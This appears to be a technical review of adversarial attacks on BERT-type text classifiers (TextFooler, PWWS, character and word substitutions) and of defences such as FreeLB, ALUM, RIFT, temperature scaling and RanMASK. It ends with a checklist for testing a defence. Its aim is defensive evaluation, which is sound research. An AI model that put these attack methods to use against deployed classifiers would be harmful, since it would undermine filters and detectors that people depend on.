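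These results don't conflict with the attack results, because the wordings that fool BERT are rare in ordinary text. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded adversarial examples, arguing that such examples often have little to do with real-world performance, so their conclusion covers only ordinary changes in text.

Even that more limited claim has exceptions. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when exposed to noisy data.

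### How far fine-tuning moves each layer

*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) compared BERT-base, GPT-2 and T5 before and after fine-tuning on the GLUE tasks. GPT-2 is a text generator, and T5 pairs an encoder with a generator.

They passed 100 sentences through both versions of a model and averaged the token vectors at each layer, giving one vector of 768 numbers per sentence. To compare the two versions of a layer, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold the 100 vectors from the pretrained model, one per row, and Y the vectors from the fine-tuned one. The entries of K = XXᵀ measure how similar each pair of sentences is according to the first model, and the entries of L = YYᵀ do the same for the second. After centring both matrices to give K′ and L′,

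$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K'_{ij}L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K'^{\,2}_{ij}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L'^{\,2}_{ij}}}$$

CKA is 1 if both models' vectors have the same pattern of similarities among the sentences and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Rotating all the vectors together or doubling their length does not change CKA. This makes it a better measure here than the distance between old and new vectors, which can be large even when the model still groups sentences in the same way.

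On most tasks, CKA fell slowly through the early layers and more sharply near the end, so fine-tuning changed the later layers most. BERT and GPT-2 changed least on RTE and on WNLI, a task about what a pronoun refers to, probably because their small training sets allow few weight updates.

The output layer uses the last layer's features, which fine-tuning changes most. Robustness could therefore change a lot too, but CKA can't show whether it increases or decreases, because Neerudu and colleagues computed it on unaltered sentences. A direct test would be to search for the edits that shift the features most, before and after fine-tuning, much as the adversarial sensitivity score does for images.

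### Eight kinds of text change

Neerudu and colleagues also altered the inputs to the fine-tuned models in eight ways:

- removing nouns;
- removing verbs;
- removing the first word;
- removing the last word;
- swapping words;
- adding irrelevant words;
- changing characters;
- switching the gender of words.

None of these alterations comes from a search for the most damaging edit, so they test resistance to messy text, not to an attacker. The robustness score is the score on altered text divided by the score on clean text, so 1 means no loss.

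Gender switches had almost no effect. Changing each character with a probability of 10% lowered scores the most overall. The table gives the clean score and the score after character changes, which is the clean score multiplied by the robustness score.

| Task | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.5 → 79 | 91.3 → 79 | 93.6 → 79 |
| QQP | 88.8 → 78 | 87.7 → 83 | 88.7 → 83 |
| MRPC | 83.1 → 36 | 72.1 → 70 | 85.9 → 56 |
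| STS-B | 84.9 → 49 | 70.2 → 37 | 86.4 → 49 |

Neerudu and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 is the most robust of the three models and BERT the least. The difference on QQP supports this, but the much larger difference on MRPC may be misleading. About two thirds of MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would get that share right. GPT-2 started not far above that level, so it would lose little accuracy by always giving that answer. BERT's 36% is roughly what a model would score by answering "not a paraphrase" almost every time, which could happen because the misspelled words no longer match.

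GPT-2's results on RTE have the same problem. Its clean accuracy was 56.7%, not much better than chance. Its robustness score with the nouns removed was 1.01, close to the 1 that a model would score if it ignored its input.

On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, BERT scored 0.05 when verbs were removed. But removing the verb usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, so a model is often right to change its answer. The results are most informative for tasks such as SST-2, where the model did well originally and the edit does not change the correct label. The three models' results on SST-2 were almost equal.

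### Classifiers built on other classifiers

Many developers fine-tune a classifier that someone else has already fine-tuned, rather than starting from the original BERT. Both the model they start with and the one they produce can classify text, so a researcher can attack each of them.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 45,688 text classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About 65% had an identifiable upstream model, meaning the model the developer started from. Twenty models accounted for 86% of all downloads, so a weakness in one popular classifier could affect many users.

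For the attacks, they chose 20 classifiers, including ten upstream–downstream pairs. They took 100 texts from the training set of each of four English review datasets: SST-2, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Amazon. They then ran six attacks:

- TextBugger and HotFlip, which mainly edit characters;
- TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words;
- SCPN, which rephrases sentences;
- an attack that uses a generative adversarial network to produce altered texts.

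The average attack success rate for a model ranged from 30% to 78%, with an overall average of 52.7%. TextFooler and PWWS succeeded most often.

In all eight pairs with a BERT-type architecture, the downstream model was easier to fool than the upstream one, while in the two ELECTRA pairs it was harder to fool. The results section gives the average increase in attack success for the BERT-type pairs as 16.84 points, but the abstract and introduction give 12.60. The smaller figure may be the average over all ten pairs, which would be 12.60 if attack success fell by about 4.4 points in each ELECTRA pair, although the introduction attributes it to BERT-type models.

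Eight results out of eight in the same direction look convincing, but most of the classifiers were built for something other than English reviews. Judging by the model names, only one pair was trained to classify reviews. Others handle Japanese or Chinese sentiment, financial news or signs of suicide risk. The two largest increases, of more than 30 and 35 points, came from these pairs:

- an English hate-speech detector and a detector of harassment in Spanish tweets;
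- a classifier of financial sentiment and one that labels company statements as environmental, social or governance matters.

None of the labels "environmental", "social" and "governance" is correct for a review of a toaster. Qin and colleagues define the success rate as the share of all adversarial texts that the model gets wrong, so a model that can't do the task could appear easy to attack. Even if they counted only changes in the model's answer, the figures would still come from models tested on text very different from their training data. In either case, a rise in the success rate may mean that the second round of fine-tuning made the model less suited to English reviews, without making it easier to fool on its own task.

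A cleaner experiment would attack each model on its own task and count only the texts it classified correctly before the attack. Until someone does this for many pairs, the claim that fine-tuning BERT again makes it less robust is plausible but unproven.

### Do downstream models inherit weaknesses?

Qin and colleagues also checked whether the texts that fooled an upstream model fooled the model built from it. They give the share that did as 78.57% in the main results but 71.3% in the introduction. The same attacks succeeded on 58.24% of texts in general. Going by the 78.57% figure, knowing which texts had fooled the upstream model raised an attacker's success rate by about 20 percentage points.

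That helps an attacker, but it isn't strong evidence of inheritance. Some texts, such as a barely positive review, are easy to attack whatever the model. Attacks on these texts would tend to fool both models in a pair even if the two had nothing in common. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this in ResNets by testing the same perturbations on networks trained from scratch. The equivalent here would be to test the vulnerable texts on an unrelated classifier with similar accuracy.

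Earlier experiments measured how often adversarial texts made to fool one model also fool another that was fine-tuned separately. Jin and colleagues found that BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB texts that had fooled the LSTM, so few texts fooled both. On MNLI, Li and colleagues found that BERT-base and BERT-large each had only about 44% accuracy on texts made to fool the other. These two models don't share any weights, so models can have many weaknesses in common without one inheriting them from the other. Similar pretraining and the same fine-tuning data may be enough to produce shared weaknesses.

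### Is ELECTRA different?

ELECTRA is an encoder pretrained on the same replaced-word task as DeBERTaV3. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is why the ELECTRA pairs became harder to fool, since many text attacks also replace words.

The idea is reasonable, but because both models in each pair had the same ELECTRA pretraining, it could explain only why both resist word replacement, not why the second resists it better than the first. There are also only two pairs, one for detecting suicide risk and one for Malay and English text, both tested on English reviews. Something about those particular models or their training data could easily be responsible.

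A simple, direct test of ELECTRA's supposed advantage would be to fine-tune ELECTRA, DeBERTaV3 and BERT on one dataset, with several seeds each, and attack them all in the same way. A developer who needs a robust text classifier could shortlist ELECTRA or DeBERTaV3 because of this possible advantage, but shouldn't assume that either will be more robust.

### Newer encoders and other languages

Newer encoders are more accurate on unaltered text but can still be fooled. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ModernBERT on both original and altered texts to tell AI-written news from human-written news. Changes to characters did relatively little harm. Under attacks that changed the meaning or phrasing, such as paraphrasing, the detector caught only 48.8% of AI-written texts when set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written ones.

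The 48.8% figure is rough because the test set has only about 109 human-written articles. A 1% error rate amounts to about one article, so a single unusual one could shift the threshold considerably. The figure also doesn't show whether ModernBERT is easier or harder to fool than BERT.

*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) gives better evidence that the choice of pretrained model matters. It compares five encoders fine-tuned on the same tweets, labelled positive or negative, and attacked in six ways. AraBERT, MARBERT and CaMeLBERT are Arabic versions of BERT. mBERT covers 104 languages, and XLM-T is a multilingual model trained on tweets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

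| Attack | AraBERT | MARBERT | CaMeLBERT | mBERT | XLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 99 | 95 | 87 | 94 |
| Adding vowel marks | 2 | 94 | 15 | 45 | 65 |
| Swapping similar-looking letters | 0 | 86 | 17 | 48 | 73 |
| Changing to dialect spellings | 91 | 97 | 64 | 65 | 80 |
| Replacing important words | 81 | 60 | 71 | 48 | 50 |
| Replacing conjunctions | 36 | 98 | 74 | 83 | 55 |
| Paraphrasing | 14 | 14 | 22 | 28 | 11 |

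Arabic writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels, and the tweets used for fine-tuning contained none. Adding these marks lowered AraBERT's accuracy from 94% to 2%, but MARBERT's only from 99% to 94%. Guessing between two classes would give about 50%, so AraBERT's 2% suggests that the attack program kept editing until it had reversed nearly every correct answer.

Since all five models had the same fine-tuning data, differences this large must come mainly from the pretrained models, including their pretraining text and how they split words into tokens. MARBERT was pretrained on tweets in many dialects, some mixed with other scripts, and Alajmi and colleagues think this messy writing made it more robust. CaMeLBERT also learned from dialects but did worst of the five on dialect spellings, so varied pretraining text doesn't guarantee robustness to every kind of variation.

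The paraphrasing results are harder to believe, because the program that wrote the paraphrases may often have reversed or removed the sentiment. All five models received the same paraphrases, which changed 83% of the text on average, and all scored far below 50%. It would be odd for five different models to misclassify most of the paraphrases if the sentiment had stayed the same.

MARBERT was the most robust model under four of the six attacks, but when the attack replaced important words, AraBERT did best and MARBERT came third. A developer choosing between encoders with similar clean accuracy should therefore fine-tune each one on the same data and test it with character, word and sentence attacks, giving the most weight to the kind that real attackers are likely to use.

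## Training BERT to resist adversarial text

Adversarial training as done on images doesn't work directly on text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so an attack has to try whole words. TextFooler needed 1,134 queries per review to attack BERT on IMDB. At that rate, attacking all 25,000 training reviews once per epoch would take about 28 million passes through the network, compared with 25,000 for ordinary fine-tuning.

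The simplest shortcut is to attack an ordinary fine-tuned model once and add the resulting texts to the training set. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with ten other defences under one set of attack rules. The method raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 19.1% to 38.6% on AG News and from 10.3% to 19.0% on IMDB. But the developer has to guess which attack to prepare for, and the added texts stay the same as the model changes during training.

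Other methods search for new adversarial changes at every training update. Some alter the vectors that represent words, which can be changed by small amounts. Others swap the words themselves, using a faster search than TextFooler's.

### Changing word vectors: FreeLB and SMART

BERT begins by looking up a vector for each token. Let X be the matrix of these vectors for one text. FreeLB, a method that Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) introduced, adds a change δ to X and trains on the result:

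$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{\delta_t\in I_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here Iₜ contains the changes that t steps can reach without their total length exceeding ε. Each update works as follows:

1. Start from a small random δ.
2. Run the model on X + δ. One backward pass gives the gradients for both δ and the weights. Store the weight gradients.
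3. Move δ a distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and shorten it if it is now longer than ε.
4. After K rounds of steps 2 and 3, average the stored gradients and update the weights once.

PGD training throws away those weight gradients, so it needs another pass for the update.

Zhu and colleagues used FreeLB to improve clean accuracy rather than security, and it raised BERT-base's GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. They describe an attacker who changes vectors as strictly stronger than one who edits text, because vectors can take values that match no word. This is true only if the perturbation limit ε is large enough for the changed vectors to reach the vectors of substitute words too.

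SMART, from Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), keeps the ordinary loss and adds two penalties. The first resembles the consistency term in TRADES and discourages the output from changing when the word vectors change slightly. These changes are at most 0.00001 per entry, so a token's 768-entry vector moves a Euclidean distance of less than 0.0003. The second penalty discourages updates that move the model's outputs far from those of its recent versions. For BERT-base, SMART raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, but only from 92.9% to 93.0% on SST-2.

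### Swapping real words during training

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, made word swaps fast enough to use in every batch. They fine-tune BERT on each clean text x and an attacked version of it, so the objective is in effect

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(x,y)+\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(x',y)\Big]$$

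where S(x) is the set of permitted rewrites. Their attack approximates the maximum by replacing one word at a time:

1. Compute the direction in which the text's final vector would have to move to raise the loss fastest.
2. Choose the word whose input vector has the largest gradient.
3. Ask a pretrained BERT for likely replacements, and discard any whose similarity to the original word is below 0.5.
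4. Try the remaining candidates and keep the one that moves the text's vector furthest in the chosen direction.
5. Repeat with the edited text.

Suppose the loss rises fastest along the first of two coordinates. One candidate moves the text's vector by (0.3, 0.9) and another by (0.5, 0.1). The attack picks the second candidate because it moves the vector further along the first coordinate, although the first candidate moves it further overall. Gradients replace most of the trial and error, and the program can attack a whole batch of texts at once.

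This training lowered TextFooler's success rate from 87.6% to 25.1% on AG News, where clean accuracy stayed at about 94%. On IMDB the success rate fell only from 99.0% to 75.3%. IMDB's longer texts give an attacker more words to try, which may explain the difference. Some of the gain may depend on a shared word list, because the training attack and TextFooler use the same kind of vectors and the same 0.5 threshold to measure word similarity.

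### Adding robustness before the task is known

A model's developer can also apply both kinds of change during pretraining. Then, as with a robust ImageNet ResNet, only the developer has to do adversarial training.

In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tested a method called ALUM, which adds a penalty to BERT's pretraining loss if its predictions change when the word vectors change slightly. They penalise changes in predictions rather than errors on the hidden word because several words may fit a gap equally well. They pretrained BERT-base on Wikipedia for a million steps and applied the penalty in the second half. They trained a control BERT without the penalty for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long.

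They then fine-tuned each model in the usual way. In SQuAD, a model must find the answer to a question in a passage, and the adversarial version adds a distracting sentence. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the right continuation of a passage when the wrong options were chosen to fool models. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores and the rest are accuracies.

| Test | BERT | BERT, longer training | ALUM |
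|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| HellaSwag | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

ALUM kept 67% of its ordinary SQuAD score on adversarial SQuAD, while the longer-trained BERT kept 63%, so better clean performance doesn't explain the whole gain. The gain on Adversarial NLI comes mostly from round 1, where the bias against BERT-large may favour any model that differs from BERT.

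ALUM's benefit therefore survives ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks. But the test sets are fixed, so they don't show whether a model trained with ALUM resists an attack that searches for adversarial text, such as TextFooler.

Meng and colleagues did run such attacks. They trained BERT further on unlabelled text with a contrastive loss, which pulls the vector zᵢ of a text towards the vector z′ᵢ of its attacked version and away from the vectors of other texts:

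$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i'/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

The constant τ controls how strongly the closest vectors count. The attack is the one described above, except that it changes the text to raise this loss, so it needs no labels. A control experiment replaced the attacked text with a back-translation, which is the original text translated into another language and back.

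The table gives TextFooler's success rate, in per cent, after ordinary fine-tuning on clean text. In the last column, the extra training used only DBpedia's encyclopedia entries.

| Task | No extra training | Back-translation | Attacked text from the task | Attacked text from DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 87.6 | 84.6 | 80.7 | 84.0 |
| Yelp | 94.3 | 91.6 | 88.2 | – |
| IMDB | 99.0 | 96.6 | 87.8 | 95.7 |
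| DBpedia | 79.3 | 76.8 | 74.5 | – |

The method helped on all four tasks, but the gains were small in the last column, which tests transfer to an unknown task. The fourth column doesn't test this, because the extra training used the new task's own texts. On IMDB, an attack success rate of 95.7% means that the model got about 4% of reviews right under attack, up from about 1%. Adding the contrastive stage to adversarial fine-tuning lowered TextFooler's success rate by only another one to two percentage points.

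No text result here matches the best image results on robust pretraining. The obvious missing experiment is to fine-tune ALUM in the ordinary way on several classification tasks and test each resulting model with word-substitution attacks.

### Does adversarial fine-tuning make BERT forget?

If pretrained features help a model resist attack, fine-tuning should preserve them. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that adversarial fine-tuning makes the model lose them, because attacked texts differ from the pretraining text and learning to handle them takes many updates. The distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights kept growing during training, and it grew more when the loss put more emphasis on robustness.

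Their method, robust informative fine-tuning (RIFT), adds a term that rewards the model for keeping information found in the original BERT's features. For each attacked text, let ŝᵢ be the features from the model in training and tᵢ the original BERT's features for the unaltered text. The added loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(\hat{s}_i,\,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(\hat{s}_i,\,t_j)}}$$

where f is a learned measure of similarity. The loss is low if ŝᵢ matches the right original text better than it matches the others in the batch. All the texts compared have the same label. Otherwise the term would push apart texts of one class while the classifier was trying to group them.

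The rest of the loss has the same form as in TRADES. Their baseline, ASCC, builds its attacks from weighted averages of the vectors for a word and its synonyms, so it can take gradient steps while staying close to real words. They tested BERT-base against the PWWS and Genetic attacks. Genetic uses a genetic algorithm, like GAversary.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
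| IMDB | Ordinary | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| IMDB | Adversarial | 78.1% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| IMDB | Adversarial, RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 89.2% | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| SNLI | Adversarial | 79.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% |
| SNLI | Adversarial, RIFT | 80.5% | 77.5% | 74.3% |

The paper also gives 74.6% as the clean IMDB accuracy of the adversarial baseline. This is slightly below the baseline's accuracy under the Genetic attack, so 78.1% is more plausible.

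RIFT improved every figure in the table over the baseline, but by at most 2.4 points, while adversarial fine-tuning added 28 to 54 points under attack. Forgetting may well occur, but it doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Two simpler remedies that keep the weights close to their pretrained values had small, inconsistent effects.

The loss of clean accuracy is a bigger concern. On unaltered IMDB reviews, RIFT's accuracy is 15 percentage points lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. If all errors are equally bad, then based on the results for the Genetic attack, RIFT is the better choice only when attackers have altered more than about 27% of the reviews. Dong and colleagues chose their settings for the highest accuracy under attack, but a developer could accept less robustness to keep more clean accuracy.

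### Why changing vectors can raise clean accuracy but barely stop word swaps

Suppose the vectors for "good" and "decent" are a distance of 1 apart. Training with ε = 0.01 makes the model's output steady within a distance of 0.01 from "good". This can reduce overfitting, since the model can no longer fit each training text with sharp changes in its output, and clean accuracy may rise. But an attacker who replaces "good" with "decent" moves the input 100 times farther than the training covers, and the output may still change sharply there.

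Li and colleagues tested this by varying ε on AG News. Ordinary BERT had 94.5% clean accuracy and 19.1% under TextFooler.

| Limit ε | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 95.4% | 30.5% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 95.5% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 94.9% | 45.8% |

Removing the limit ε gave the same results as setting it to 1. If each step has length α, t steps can move the vectors at most tα from the originals, so an ε larger than tα has no effect and only the number of steps limits the distance. Li and colleagues therefore removed ε and took more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB, in a version they call FreeLB++. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB, and its clean accuracy was slightly above ordinary BERT's on both. With too many steps, accuracy fell again, probably because the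 altered vectors no longer resembled the original text.

The gain did not extend to every attack. Against BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ scored 41.8%, slightly below the 43.9% of ordinary FreeLB.

### The 2025 benchmark

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compared newer defences on six tasks. These are some of its results for BERT-base on SST-2, in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
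|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 |
| PGD | 92.6 | 8.7 | 34.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0 | 8.6 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2 | 15.5 | 39.4 |
| TTSO | 91.7 | 41.6 | 50.9 |
| TTSO++ | 91.8 | 43.3 | 53.3 |

FreeLB again raised clean accuracy a little and barely helped against TextFooler. This is partly because Wang and Lin took five steps of 0.03 from a random start of at most 0.05, so a change could not exceed 0.2, although the nominal limit was 1. They did not test FreeLB++.

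TTSO, or training-time temperature scaling, is by far the most effective defence in the table apart from TTSO++, a variant of it. It is also cheap. With RoBERTa-base on SST-2, training took 1.1 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2.6 times for FreeLB and 6.3 times for PGD. During training, it divides the class scores s by a temperature T, here 10, before turning them into probabilities:

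$$p_c=\frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/T}}$$

TTSO++ adds half the entropy of the model's prediction (a measure of its uncertainty) to the temperature. With two classes the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature never exceeds 10.35. Such a small change is unlikely to make a large difference, and TTSO++ gained less than two points over TTSO under TextFooler.

The large gain from TTSO may overstate the model's robustness. To give the right class a probability of 99% at T = 10, a two-class model needs a gap of about 46 between its scores. Without dividing by T, that gap gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. If TextFooler deletes an important word and the gap falls to 40, the reported probability of the right class is still 1 after rounding. The model may be just as easy to fool, but TextFooler no longer has a signal showing which words matter. Vanishing gradients make PGD fail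 on images in a similar way.

### Recalibrating a model before attacking it

Raina, Tan and colleagues, who proposed high-temperature training, had already identified this problem in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). They took an ordinary DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the MR film-review sentences and multiplied its scores by a constant. No prediction changed, so the same adversarial texts could still fool the model, but its accuracy under TextFooler appeared to rise from 17.8% to 54.4%.

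An attacker who can read the model's scores can undo this. The attacker uses a set of labelled texts to find the temperature at which the model's probabilities best match how often it is right, then runs TextFooler on the model rescaled with that temperature. The resulting adversarial texts also fool the original model. Rescaling returned the accuracy under attack to 17.8%.

Under the same check, the accuracy of DDi-AT, a published form of adversarial training, fell from 56.5% to 18.4% against TextFooler. A step that rescales gradients during training had accidentally made the model extremely confident.

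High-temperature training still improved robustness after recalibration, but the gain was much smaller. When Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa at T = 200, its accuracy under TextFooler after recalibration was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for the same training at the normal temperature. On the same dataset, Wang and Lin report a rise from 9.9% to 47.8% for DeBERTa with TTSO. They used a different temperature and version of DeBERTa, but they also ran TextFooler with its default settings, which do not include recalibration. Most of that 38-point gain, and of the gain on SST-2, may therefore not reflect real robustness.

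The safest reading of the 2025 benchmark is that high-temperature training adds little overhead and gives a real but modest benefit. The benchmark's ranking of the defences needs to be rerun with recalibrated models.

### Random copies, votes and detectors

Some defences work while the model is in use. SAFER makes many copies of each input, replaces words in them with randomly chosen synonyms, and combines the model's answers. RanMASK also combines answers from many copies, but it hides random words instead of replacing them with synonyms.

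Published results for these methods depend heavily on the rules. Under TextFooler on IMDB, SAFER with BERT scored 39.5% in the tests by Li and colleagues and 88.1% in those by Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*. Li and colleagues identified two choices that can make such a difference, and measured both on AG News:

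| SAFER's set-up | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|
| Scores averaged, attacker has a different synonym list | 31.8% |
| Scores averaged, attacker has the same synonym list | 46.6% |
| Copies vote on the class | 78.6% |

A defender can't choose the attacker's synonyms, so a test is realistic only if the attack uses a different synonym list from the defense. Voting among the copies makes a defense look stronger than it is, much as overconfidence does. Nearly all the copies agree at first, so swapping one word often leaves the vote unchanged, and the attack drops that word. Li and colleagues recommend averaging the copies' scores instead when testing whether a method works.

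Even without a defence, BERT's accuracy under attack varies between papers. On SST-2 under the TextFooler attack, it is 39.8% in Bao and colleagues' tests and 6.6% in Wang and Lin's. A defended model's accuracy therefore means little without the undefended model's accuracy from the same test.

Bao and colleagues' own method, ADFAR, trains BERT to detect attacked texts as well as classify them. It replaces some words in any text it flags with random common synonyms, then classifies the result. It kept 89.2% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, with no loss of accuracy on clean text. But its detector was trained on texts produced by TextFooler, and the random replacement is partly meant to confuse the attack's search. An attacker who knew about the defence could average over many random replacements, as Athalye and colleagues did to break image defences.

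### Certified defences

Interval bound propagation is one way to certify a text classifier's answers. It starts with the range of values a word's vector could take under the allowed substitutions, then computes the range of each later value, layer by layer. If the right class has the highest score throughout the final range, no allowed substitution can change the answer. The calculation depends on the network's architecture, and Bao and colleagues consider it hard to adapt to models like BERT.

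SAFER and RanMASK offer guarantees that work with any architecture. Suppose RanMASK receives a 40-word text, shows the model four random words at a time, and counts each answer as a vote. If an attacker changes three words, about 72% of the possible selections contain none of them, so the model's answers on those can't change. The attacker can therefore shift at most 28% of the votes, and a class with more than 78% keeps its majority. In practice, RanMASK estimates these shares from a random sample of selections, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

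Hiding 90% of the words in each text with RanMASK lowered BERT's clean accuracy on AG News from 94.5% to 91.7%. Of the certified methods Li and colleagues review, only RanMASK doesn't assume the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

### Which defences have faced an adapted attack

An adapted attack takes account of how the defence works. Raina and colleagues used one called recalibration against PGD, FreeLB, ASCC, DDi-AT and high-temperature training. Under TextFooler on MR, PGD, FreeLB and DDi-AT then ended no more than two points above the undefended model, and ASCC ended slightly below it.

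The main tests of the other methods are weaker. Zhu et al. and Jiang et al. mainly used ordinary benchmarks, and Liu et al. mainly used fixed adversarial ones. Meng et al., Dong et al., Bao et al. and, for FreeLB++, Li et al. used standard attacks, but their results came before the recalibration check. The gains from FreeLB++ and from training on word swaps are therefore promising but need confirming.

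### Choosing and checking a defence

1. Decide which edits a real attacker could make, whether the attacker can see the model's scores, and how many clean errors are acceptable in exchange for robustness. If attacks are rare, ordinary fine-tuning may be the better choice.
2. Fine-tune an undefended model with several seeds, attack it, and keep the results as the baseline. Take the attack's synonyms from a different source than any used in training.
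3. Try vector changes with many steps, as in FreeLB++, if attackers could use many kinds of edit. Try word swaps during training if synonyms are the main threat. Choose the number of steps or swaps by measuring clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on validation texts.
4. Add a higher training temperature if it helps after recalibration. If someone offers a robustly pretrained encoder, fine-tune it and an ordinary encoder in the same way and attack both.
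5. Recalibrate each defended model, attack the rescaled version, and test the resulting texts on the original. Average scores instead of counting votes, and average over random draws if the defence uses them.
6. Run at least one attack that played no part in training, and also try the texts that fooled the undefended model. If these work better than a direct attack, the direct attack is failing.
7. Have people read a sample of the successful texts to check that the correct label has not changed. Then compare the defended and undefended models on the same held-out texts, reporting clean accuracy beside accuracy under each attack.
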